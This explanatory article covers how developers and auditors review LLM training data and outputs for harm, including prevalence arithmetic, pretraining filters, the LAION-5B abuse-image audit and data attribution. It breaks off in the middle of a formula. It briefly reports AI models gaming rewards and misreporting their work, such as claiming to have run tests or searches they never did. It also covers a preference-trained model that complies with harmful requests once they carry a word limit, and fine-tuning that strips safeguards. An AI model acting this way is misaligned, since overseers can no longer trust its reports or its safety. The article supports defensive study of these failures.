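# Reviewing training data and model outputs for high-risk patterns

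## What is reviewed, and how finds are counted

Developers build a large language model, a program that produces text, by training it on an enormous body of existing writing and then shaping its behaviour with examples, comparisons and rewards. Reviewers search this training material and the text the model produces for patterns that point to harmful behaviour. A find could be weapon-making instructions in a web archive, or a coding assistant repeatedly claiming to have run tests it never ran. Developers do most of this searching, before and after they release a model. Outside auditors, academics and regulators do some of it, but they have access to much less material.

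Companies report on this work in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, included a "Reinforcement learning behavior review". By June 2026, an Anthropic card had separate sections for a training-data review, monitoring of the model's use inside the company, and an automated audit of the model's behaviour.

### The material, from first training to daily use

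Training starts with the pretraining corpus, a collection of text or images, much of it from the web, that is too large for anyone to read through. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a joint statement of research priorities by AI scientists from companies, universities and government institutes, notes that researchers have found harmful, abusive and even illegal content in common pretraining sets. It also notes that such content has sometimes made the resulting system less safe and sometimes safer. A find in the corpus is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that the model will misbehave.

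Post-training data comes next, in much smaller sets. Demonstrations are example answers that the model learns to imitate. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, one of them marked as better, and training moves the model towards that one. Harm in these sets can be hard to spot item by item. A single preference for the more flattering of two answers isn't alarming, but the *Singapore Consensus* points out that training a chatbot to say what users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions.

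In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks inside a software environment, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt leaves a transcript, which is the full record of the model's messages, its tool calls (commands it sends to other software) and, where available, its written reasoning. Reviewers look mainly for reward hacking, in which the model earns the score through a shortcut that the task's designer did not intend. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes checking transcripts throughout training, because a model that is still learning may discover shortcuts that earlier screening missed. In its logs, confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts for the whole run, but this figure includes only the hacks that the checks caught. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes using transcripts to repair the environments themselves, with 305 fixes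 merged across 114 environment repositories during one run. One public coding environment had revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another had let the model read the correct fix in the project's history.

Before release, evaluators give the model prepared questions and tasks and review its outputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that evaluators usually choose these prompts because they are difficult, dangerous or adversarial, so the outputs are a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

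Deployment logs record what users asked and what the model did. They are the closest evidence of ordinary use, but even a developer sees only part of them. Williams and co-authors, who work at OpenAI, studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

The study used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, employee and Enterprise traffic, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. A failure that arises mainly in business software could therefore be common there but absent from the 1.3 million chats. A separate analysis covered Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using roughly 120,000 records from the company's own staff.

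### Who can see it

Auditors classify access by how much they can examine. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs, white-box access lets them examine the model's internals, and outside-the-box access covers documents, code, data and the developer's own test results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes which access different investigators have. The model's owner has the training data and the weights, which are the numbers the model learned. A company that deploys someone else's model has its own logs and tool-call traces, but not the weights or training data. A regulator who investigates after an incident has inputs and outputs, and needs the owner's cooperation to get more.

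| Material | Developer | Company deploying the model | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Yes | No | If public, or by permission |
| Demonstrations and preference pairs | Yes | No | If public, or by permission |
| Reinforcement-learning transcripts | Yes | No | By permission |
| Test outputs | From its own tests | From its own tests | From its own tests |
| Deployment logs | Yes, within privacy limits | From its own use | By permission; some public chat collections |

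*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had only black-box API access, though a few government institutes had tested deeper arrangements. Public disclosure does little to make up for this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish, and the average was 40.69 out of 100. Training data and usage data were among the most opaque subjects. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for the resources that go into a model. Companies that release a model's weights don't necessarily release its data, and three that release weights, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged about 30 of 100 overall. The index measures only public disclosure, so an auditor under contract may see more than these scores suggest.

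Companies have reasons to limit access because, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out, people can extract training data or copy a model's abilities even through an API. The same paper argues that more data or computing power can sometimes replace access to the model. There may be no such substitute for the training data itself. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) considers a legal mandate that would let qualified auditors query a developer's training data without reading all of it.

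Developers also miss some behaviour, because outside researchers and users often encounter things that did not appear in controlled testing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) therefore concludes that no single actor has complete visibility.

### Finding, discovering, estimating

Sometimes reviewers know exactly what they want to find, such as abuse imagery or instructions for making a nerve agent. They can write a description, search for matches and remove them, but the search may miss some of the material.

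Discovering an unknown failure pattern is a different job, because reviewers have no description to search with until someone notices the pattern. A failure pattern is a kind of harmful or wrong behaviour that recurs under describable conditions. Williams and colleagues give the example of "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. A few clear cases may be enough for discovery, and reviewers can look wherever they expect trouble.

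Estimating how often a failure will occur requires a sample that resembles real use and a definition that stays fixed. Williams and colleagues therefore audit for new misbehaviour first, add what they find to their list, and fix the measuring procedure for each entry before counting. They repeat the count with the same procedure after release.

When reviewers treat a search for failures as an estimate of how common failures are, the resulting numbers mean very little, whether they are alarming or comforting. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an earlier GPT-5 model met OpenAI's standard in only 27% of more than 1,000 test conversations about severe mental health symptoms. OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses. The 73% failure rate helps engineers compare two models, but it doesn't estimate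 how often ChatGPT fails people in distress.

All three jobs involve more text than people can read, so reviewers rely on software. A grader is a language model instructed to label each response or transcript for a stated behaviour. Williams and colleagues had theirs judge only the final response in each conversation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. Two complaints about a late parcel would have similar embeddings even if they shared few words, so software could group them. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. They may contain information that the output lacks, but reading them requires white-box access, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sets out, whereas a grader or an embedding needs only the text.

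### Counting

Prevalence is the share of items that show a given failure, and it depends on whether the items are, for example, messages or users. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, but 0.07% of users active in a given week, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A small share can still represent many people. The newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07% of more than 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people.

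Severity is how much harm one case does. A risk assessment needs severity and likelihood together, and a prevalence figure supplies only the likelihood.

Recall is the share of truly bad items that reviewers find, and precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad. Reviewers can usually raise recall by flagging more items, but this also produces more false alarms. When the harm is rare, they get many false alarms for each additional bad item they find.

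Suppose a reviewer has 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. The reviewer runs a classifier, a program that sorts items into harmful and harmless, with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,090 flagged items, 90 are harmful, so precision is about 8%.

For prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the general rule is:

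precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 1% of the items were bad instead of 0.01%, the same classifier would flag 9,000 bad items and 990 good ones, and its precision would be 90%, purely because bad items are more common. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Having only 8% of flags be real may be acceptable, depending on the purpose of the review. Someone looking for examples can read the 1,090 flagged items and will find about one real example in every twelve. Someone estimating prevalence has a bigger problem, because dividing the flags by the total gives 0.11%, eleven times the true figure. Subtracting the expected false positives corrects this only if the reviewer knows the false-positive rate almost exactly. If the rate were really 0.11% and the reviewer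 assumed 0.1%, the corrected estimate would still be about twice the true figure. Graders also make errors, so the same caution applies to them.

Recall is harder to check than precision. A reviewer can measure precision by reading the flagged items, but the ten missed items are among 998,910 that nobody flagged, or about one in every 100,000. Reading a few thousand of those at random would almost certainly find none of the ten.

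### Three failures in a million conversations

Suppose a team reviews 1,000,000 conversations drawn at random from a service that handles 100 million a day. The model has three failures, with prevalences of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The expected count of each failure is its prevalence times the number of conversations. The table also shows the precision the classifier above would have if the team used it to search for each failure separately, with about 1,000 false alarms each time.

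| Prevalence of the failure | Expected cases in the review | Precision of the classifier | Expected cases per day in the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 47% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.009% | 10 |

A team reviewing a million conversations can hardly miss the 1-in-1,000 failure. Its sample would contain about ten cases of the 1-in-100,000 failure, which is enough to recognise a pattern if someone separates them from the false alarms. The expected count for the 1-in-10-million failure is 0.1, so ten teams each reviewing a different million conversations would have one case between them on average. Most of the teams would have none, but they could not conclude that the failure is absent, since users would run into it about ten times a day.

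Williams and colleagues use nearly the same figures to describe the limits of their own method. They write that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The daily volume of 100 million is an assumption, but it is modest compared with the 800 million weekly users that Platformer reported for ChatGPT.

The missing case matters more if the failure is severe. If one case of the 1-in-10-million failure does 10,000 times as much damage as one case of the 1-in-1,000 failure, the two do equal harm over time. But the review would contain about a thousand examples of the milder failure and probably none of the more severe one.

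## Searching and classifying pretraining text and images

Random samples of web pages miss rare material, just as samples of conversations do. But developers assemble a pretraining corpus before training, so reviewers who know what they are looking for can search all of it. They can use a random sample to estimate how common a kind of page is, and a full search to retrieve the pages.

### Sampling the web

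Most studies begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which many developers take training text, or with C4 and FineWeb, two filtered collections of its pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) labelled a million pages from each of the three. They looked for five harms and sorted pages into safe, topical (discussing a harm, as a clinical guideline on eating disorders does) and toxic (promoting a harm, as a pro-anorexia forum does).

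Three million pages were too many to label by hand, so the team wrote a detailed prompt and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label them. To test the prompt, the team needed pages with enough harmful content. It ran a deliberately over-inclusive prompt on a million random pages, which left about 50,000 candidates, and assembled 491 test pages, mostly from these. Two experts labelled the test pages by hand. The table shows how well GPT-4o did on the test pages and what share of each collection it then marked as toxic.

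| Harm | Precision | Recall | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm, such as health disinformation | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
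| Any toxic content | 0.87 | 0.79 | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

C4 and FineWeb had already been through keyword filters, and sexual content is much rarer in both than in Common Crawl. Hate and illegal activities are about as common as in Common Crawl, while ideological harm is more than twice as common in both collections. Self-inflicted harm is about half as common in C4 but nearly twice as common in FineWeb. The increases may be partly because the collections' quality filters drop shopping sites, which raises the share of everything else.

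These percentages are less exact than they look. Up to a third of the test pages were toxic, compared with a few percent of web pages, and precision usually falls as the harm gets rarer. But ordinary pages may be easier to judge than the test pages. Experts could measure the precision directly by reading a few hundred of the pages that GPT-4o flagged in the three collections.

The over-inclusive prompt caught all of about 200 harmful pages in a trial, but the team had found those pages by typing the topics of its own scheme into search engines, so the trial left out harmful pages that nobody would think to search for. The main prompt also works poorly with other models. Given the same prompt and test pages, Google's Gemma 2 27B found 23% of the toxic pages and a version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%.

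### Word lists and full-text indexes

Searching with a word list takes the fewest resources. The reviewer supplies slurs or the names of drugs or pathogens, and a program returns every document that contains any of them. Scanning a whole corpus for each new word would take far too long, so engineers first build a full-text index, which records which documents contain each word and where.

In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built such an index for 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text. The text came from FineWeb-2, which the Swiss AI project had filtered to train its language model. Indexing the German part took nearly eight hours. Most queries then took a fraction of a second, but searches that tolerate misspellings averaged about 3.5 seconds in German.

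Reviewers can search such an index for an exact word, a phrase, a phrase with an extra word or two inside it, or a combination of terms. They can also paste in a passage from a model's output to check whether the model copied it from its training data. When the team tried this with random extracts of up to 300 words from the small Swiss German index, the search found at least 98.7% of them.

Simpler data structures support fewer kinds of queries. A Bloom filter uses little memory, but it can show only whether a term is certainly absent or possibly present, not which documents contain it. Infini-gram finds exact strings quickly in very large corpora, but Altemir Marinas and colleagues note that it doesn't support the combined queries their index can run.

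Someone still has to read the search hits, because a simple count would treat harmless pages the same as harmful ones. A search for "vaccines cause autism" returned pages that make the claim, but also a parenting site that refutes it and a report of the court ruling against it. Another search used "transtrenders", an insult for people whom the speaker accuses of pretending to be transgender. The top results included an essay asking people to stop using the word and the website of an investment firm called Transtrend.

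The Swiss team argues that sampling can miss small clusters of toxic pages. This is a fair criticism of earlier work, some of which covered only 1% of one Common Crawl release. But searching the team's index can also miss harmful pages. All the queries they tested match words or their spellings, so a search won't find a page that describes a harm in unexpected words until someone guesses those words.

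### Classifiers in cascade

A classifier can classify a whole document instead of single words, but running a good one hundreds of millions of times takes a lot of compute. Developers therefore often use a cascade, in which a fast filter runs on everything and a slower model runs only on what the filter flags.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter to find biology text related to weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The term list cleared 91.58% of pretraining documents without the classifier. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for model training.

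The weakness of a cascade is that the later stage never sees what the earlier stage lets through. Its overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage:

recall of the cascade = *r*₁ × *r*₂

Here *r*₂ is the share of harmful documents that the classifier catches among those that reach it. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful documents that reach it, the cascade catches 81%. Likewise, if each stage wrongly flags 5% of the harmless documents that reach it, the cascade wrongly flags only 0.25%.

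A cascade can also fail in ways that this arithmetic doesn't account for. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless examples. A large model with written instructions did best on this test, scoring 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but it cost too much to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

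Chen and co-authors built a filter in which a small model scanned all the data and a large model checked what the small one flagged. A model trained on the remaining data did slightly better on questions about dangerous topics than one trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier worked better on its own. Chen and co-authors suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they had used to compare the classifiers. High scores on artificial documents are therefore weak evidence that a filter works on a real corpus.

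### Known images and the LAION-5B case

Possessing child sexual abuse imagery is a crime in most countries, so reviewers can't draw a sample and look at it. Instead, they compare hashes, which are short codes computed from files, with the hashes of known images. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can identify altered copies because it stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes.

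Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of images that their analysts have confirmed as abuse material. A match lets a reviewer report and remove an image without opening it. The method can't recognise an image that no analyst has examined.

The best-known case concerns LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION released in March 2022. It contained about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption, but not the images themselves. Developers trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

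In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit of LAION's data. He used LAION's scores to select the links most likely to lead to explicit images, then used PhotoDNA to compare those images with the lists. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped confirm the matches. Thiel also looked for images with embeddings close to those of confirmed images, which could reveal cases missing from the lists. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations had validated 1,008 of them.

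The true number was probably higher, since many links had stopped working and the hash lists are incomplete. The 3,226 entries are about one in 1.8 million of the 5.85 billion total, so a random sample of a million entries would more likely than not have contained none of them. Thiel found them because he knew what to look for and had hash lists to match against.

LAION took the dataset offline that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups. LAION could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, and the new release did not change models that developers had trained on the old one.

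Other datasets had the same problem. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre reported about 680 known or suspected abuse images in NudeNet, a collection of some 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build nudity detectors. More than 250 academic works had used or cited it. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in material it had gathered for AI training. Amazon said it removed them before training, and that it sets its matching threshold low, which produces many false alarms. Its figure therefore counts flagged items and can't be compared with Thiel's count of confirmed images.

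### What filtering changes in the model

Developers filter a corpus because they expect filtering to change the resulting model. The most direct way to check is to train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, then compare them.

O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They preferred to remove too much rather than miss something. For both filtered models, they removed every pretraining document that the word list caught, 8.42% of the total. They used the cascade only for one model's final stage of training, where it cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

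They tested the models with public biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models had to answer without seeing the options, they did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests outside biology did not noticeably fall.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of documents. A few hundred steps of this often undo the usual safeguards. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed, over ten times what the alternatives in the study withstood. That much training still takes little computing power for a determined attacker. O'Brien and co-authors argue that good documents would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the question set and document collection they borrowed had cost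 over $200,000 to make.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of the topic prevented this, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Kyle O'Brien has since warned on the forum LessWrong that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution when it isn't sufficient alone.

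Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues report that their best filter lowered accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the 33% reduction they report is a third of the model's small advantage over guessing. The model's general abilities did not decline significantly. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so it is hard to predict how the same filter would affect a much stronger model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could undo the filter's effect, leaving that for later work.

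Filtering parts of documents, rather than whole ones, can remove more unwanted knowledge while losing less useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents must either keep such phrases or throw away a lot of useful English. Rathi and Radford instead labelled individual tokens and trained models that learned nothing from predicting the unwanted ones.

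They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and compared models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model would have needed only 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which is encouraging, but leading commercial models are much larger than 1.8 billion parameters. *DETER* (2026) goes further by training against medical text during pretraining. Combined with document filtering, this made medical knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning in models of up to about a billion parameters.

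Filtering also forces a developer to make one decision for all users about which knowledge to leave out of a model, even though a vaccine laboratory may need virology that should be left out for everyone else. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an experiment with AE Studio in which only removable parts of the network learn from sensitive text. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a part worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic has not used the method in its products, and says that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

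These studies all remove knowledge. O'Brien and co-authors discuss earlier experiments in which removing toxic language sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model can be rude or compliant without precise information, whereas a laboratory procedure requires facts found in few documents. If they are right, the success of filtering out weapons biology is no reason to expect that filtering will prevent insults or deception. A content filter also can't catch training data whose harm doesn't show in the text.

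### What filters get wrong

A filter that can't separate discussion from promotion will remove a lot of useful text. In FineWeb, Mendu and colleagues labelled 10.6% of pages as topical (discussing harmful subjects) and 3.9% as toxic (promoting harm), so a filter that removed both would discard almost three useful pages for each harmful one. News reports are especially hard to classify because a page that quotes a hateful speech contains the hateful words without endorsing them. GPT-4o often misjudged such pages, and a smaller classifier that the team trained on GPT-4o's labels made the same mistake.

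Errors also affect some groups of people more than others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters that developers have used on pretraining data: a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms and two classifiers. They tested the filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. The list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. It also flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4% of them.

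The comparison used only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the percentages show which groups a particular list flags most often within that material. They don't show what share of all writing about transgender people the list would delete. The bias also varies by filter. The list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often, because it contains no vocabulary aimed at them.

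Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, including one about a drag queen character who resembles the activist Sylvia Rivera. This figure probably exaggerates the filters' error rate, because the researchers chose extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions. Still, if the rate for ordinary text is close to 88.5%, these filters mostly remove sentences that people would keep.

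The filters also miss harm. Stranisci and co-authors gave about 257,000 sentences that the filters hadn't flagged to three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Each guardrail marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe, often for privacy or copyright, which the filters weren't designed to detect. But the students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, so these figures don't reliably measure how much harm the filters missed.

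Dialect and reclaimed slurs cause a related error. Some queer writers call themselves by words that others use as insults, and Stranisci and colleagues cite research that found harmful-speech detectors do worst on text by the communities they are meant to protect. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Word lists flag the same words regardless of who uses them, and classifiers are trained on labels from annotators who may not know the dialect.

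Coverage of languages other than English is thinner still. The studies by Mendu and by Stranisci used only English text. The Swiss team searched its index for abusive words, but its lists had 75 terms for French, 53 for German and 24 for Italian. A search may find less abuse in Italian only because the list is shorter.

### What outsiders can inspect

Anyone with enough storage can repeat these searches on an open corpus such as FineWeb. For most commercial models, outsiders must rely on what the developer chooses to publish. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI did write in its open-weight model's documentation that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Outsiders can't check how much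 the filter caught because the training data isn't public.

The EU AI Act is one of two laws that now require some disclosure. Under it, companies that put a general-purpose model on the market must publish a summary of its training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. The official template asks developers to name large public datasets and to describe licensed data, user data and synthetic data. For web pages they collected themselves, they must list the top 10% of internet domains by volume, with a lower requirement for small companies. They must also describe how they removed illegal content. Developers report the amount of data in very broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text.

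California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to provide a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, approximate size, any personal or copyrighted material, and any cleaning. xAI sued to block the law shortly before it took effect, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

The most informative summaries have been for models whose training data was already largely open. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project both completed the EU template for such models. The statements that OpenAI and Anthropic posted for California mostly describe kinds of source, such as the public web, licensed material and user data, rather than naming datasets.

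A summary that names a public dataset is useful because auditors can obtain the dataset and search it themselves. If a developer had listed LAION-5B in 2022, the summary would not have mentioned the abuse images, but Thiel could have used it to identify which models they might have affected. Even a complete list of domains is not enough for pages that a company collected itself, because auditors need the content of those pages to match against a hash list or run through a classifier.

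## Linking training examples to the behaviours they cause

A search of the training data can find text that looks harmful, but it can't show whether that text changed the model. Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour. Reviewers can start from a model's behaviour and look for the examples that caused it, or start from a dataset and predict what a model will learn from it.

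The direct way to measure one example's effect is to retrain the model without it. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a study of attribution for image generators, describes this as exact but far too computationally demanding for large modern models. Measuring every example in a dataset of 400,000 would require 400,000 extra training runs. The results could still be misleading, because if two examples are near-copies, removing either one changes little, although removing both might change a lot. Most methods therefore estimate the effect from a single trained model.

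### Influence functions

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training examples. The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. An influence function uses gradients to estimate how a behaviour would change if one example counted a little more in training:

influence of *z* on *φ* = −∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

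*z* is the training example and *L*(*z*) is its loss. The behaviour *φ* must be a number, such as the log-probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change. The last two terms, with the minus sign, estimate how the trained weights would move if *z* counted for more. Multiplying by the gradient of *φ* turns that movement into a change in behaviour.

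Suppose a model has a single parameter, the behaviour's gradient is 3, the example's gradient is −2 and the curvature is 4. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so giving the example more weight in training would strengthen the behaviour. With a curvature of 1, the influence would be 6. When curvature is high, changing the parameter sharply raises the loss on the rest of the training data, so one example can't move it far.

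The statistician Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017, and Roger Grosse and colleagues scaled them up to large language models in 2023. The main obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which would have 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has settled at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss surface, which does not accurately describe a large network.

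For someone investigating harm, a more serious weakness is that the user must choose a specific answer to trace, and the method tends to return training examples that share its words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which keyword matching found the source of a fact at least as well as influence methods did. This reliance on shared words is tolerable when tracing a fact, but it makes the method much less useful for tracing flattery or bad advice, which a model can express in many different ways.

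### Comparing gradients directly

Leaving out the Hessian makes attribution much faster and reduces it to comparing two gradients, one for the unsafe answers and one for the training example. Cosine similarity measures how closely their directions agree, from 1 when they point the same way, through 0 when they are perpendicular, to −1 when they are opposed. A high score means that training on the example pushes the weights in a direction that makes the unsafe answers more likely.

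In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a filter called DABUF on this idea. They compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection so that they could compare tens of thousands of examples. To test the filter, they mixed 97 unsafe conversations from the public ToxicChat collection into about 41,700 safe ones. In a second test, they used 65 unsafe conversations from XSTest-Response instead. For each method, they removed the 100 examples it ranked most unsafe and retrained the model. The table shows how many held-out harmful prompts still drew an unsafe answer. Wildguard and Llama Guard are classifiers that other researchers trained to recognise harmful text.

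| Training data | Llama 3 8B, ToxicChat | Llama 3 8B, XSTest | Gemma 2 9B, ToxicChat | Gemma 2 9B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the unsafe examples | 28 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 27 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Without Llama Guard's top 100 | 27 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 27 of 30 | 6 of 20 |
| Without Wildguard's top 100 | 27 of 30 | 3 of 20 | 24 of 30 | 4 of 20 |
| Without DABUF's top 100 | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 30 | 3 of 20 |

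DABUF did best in every column, though in two of them its lead over Wildguard was a single prompt. On XSTest with Llama 3, DABUF and Llama Guard found the same number of planted examples, yet removing DABUF's selection left 1 unsafe answer and removing Llama Guard's left 10. The two methods may have caught different examples, and some examples may do much more damage than others. This is only weak evidence, because there were 20 test prompts and no repeated training runs were reported.

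Attribution did not always beat classifiers at the simpler task of spotting the planted examples. On a score that combines precision and recall, where 100 is perfect, DABUF beat Wildguard by 52.0 to 44.5 on ToxicChat but lost by 74.1 to 85.9 on XSTest. Pan and co-authors say DABUF lost on XSTest because the harm there is explicit and classifiers like Wildguard have trained on similar text.

The method also depended on a classifier. Most words in a long unsafe answer are ordinary, and their gradients obscure those of the few harmful words. Pan and colleagues therefore used Llama Guard to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, checked these by hand, and searched for others with similar gradients. If the classifier had recognised none of the harm, they would have had no examples to base the search on.

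Short answers didn't need this step. In a test where the model guessed occupations from biographies, Pan and colleagues planted 150 gender-biased examples among 10,000 others. DABUF scored up to 0.53 out of 1 at finding them, against 0.09 for a search based on embeddings. Retraining without the 100 examples DABUF ranked highest cut the gender gap in one model's guesses from 0.08 to 0.02, but only from 0.16 to 0.14 in the other model's guesses. All the planted examples in each experiment came from one source, and a real dataset would probably contain a more varied mixture. Pan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could manipulate the scores to hide unsafe data.

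*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, supports the retraining result in one of its settings. Removing the 30 examples that a gradient method called LESS ranked highest made models safer than removing Wildguard's top 30.

### The OLMo 2 case

Planted examples are convenient because researchers know which examples caused the behaviour. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a failure in OLMo 2 that nobody had planted. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops this family of open models, published the post-training data and copies of the model saved between training stages. After learning from demonstrations, the model trained on 378,341 preference pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

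DPO made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with some harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction. When Xiao and Aranguri asked it to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, it refused both before and after DPO. When they added "(no more than 50 words)", it still refused before DPO but complied in 95 of 100 attempts afterwards. That was an extreme case. On 120 harmful requests with similar formatting instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real chats, the model complied in 7.63% of its responses after DPO. Without the formatting instruction, it almost never did. Safety tests usually present harmful requests alone, so they would miss this.

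To trace the failure, Xiao and Aranguri compared activations rather than gradients. They had the model from before DPO read a prompt followed by each of two responses, and averaged its activations at one layer over the words of each response. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector, a list of numbers that marks a direction:

behaviour-change vector = *ā*(prompt, response after DPO) − *ā*(prompt, response before DPO)

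datapoint vector = *ā*(prompt, accepted response) − *ā*(prompt, rejected response)

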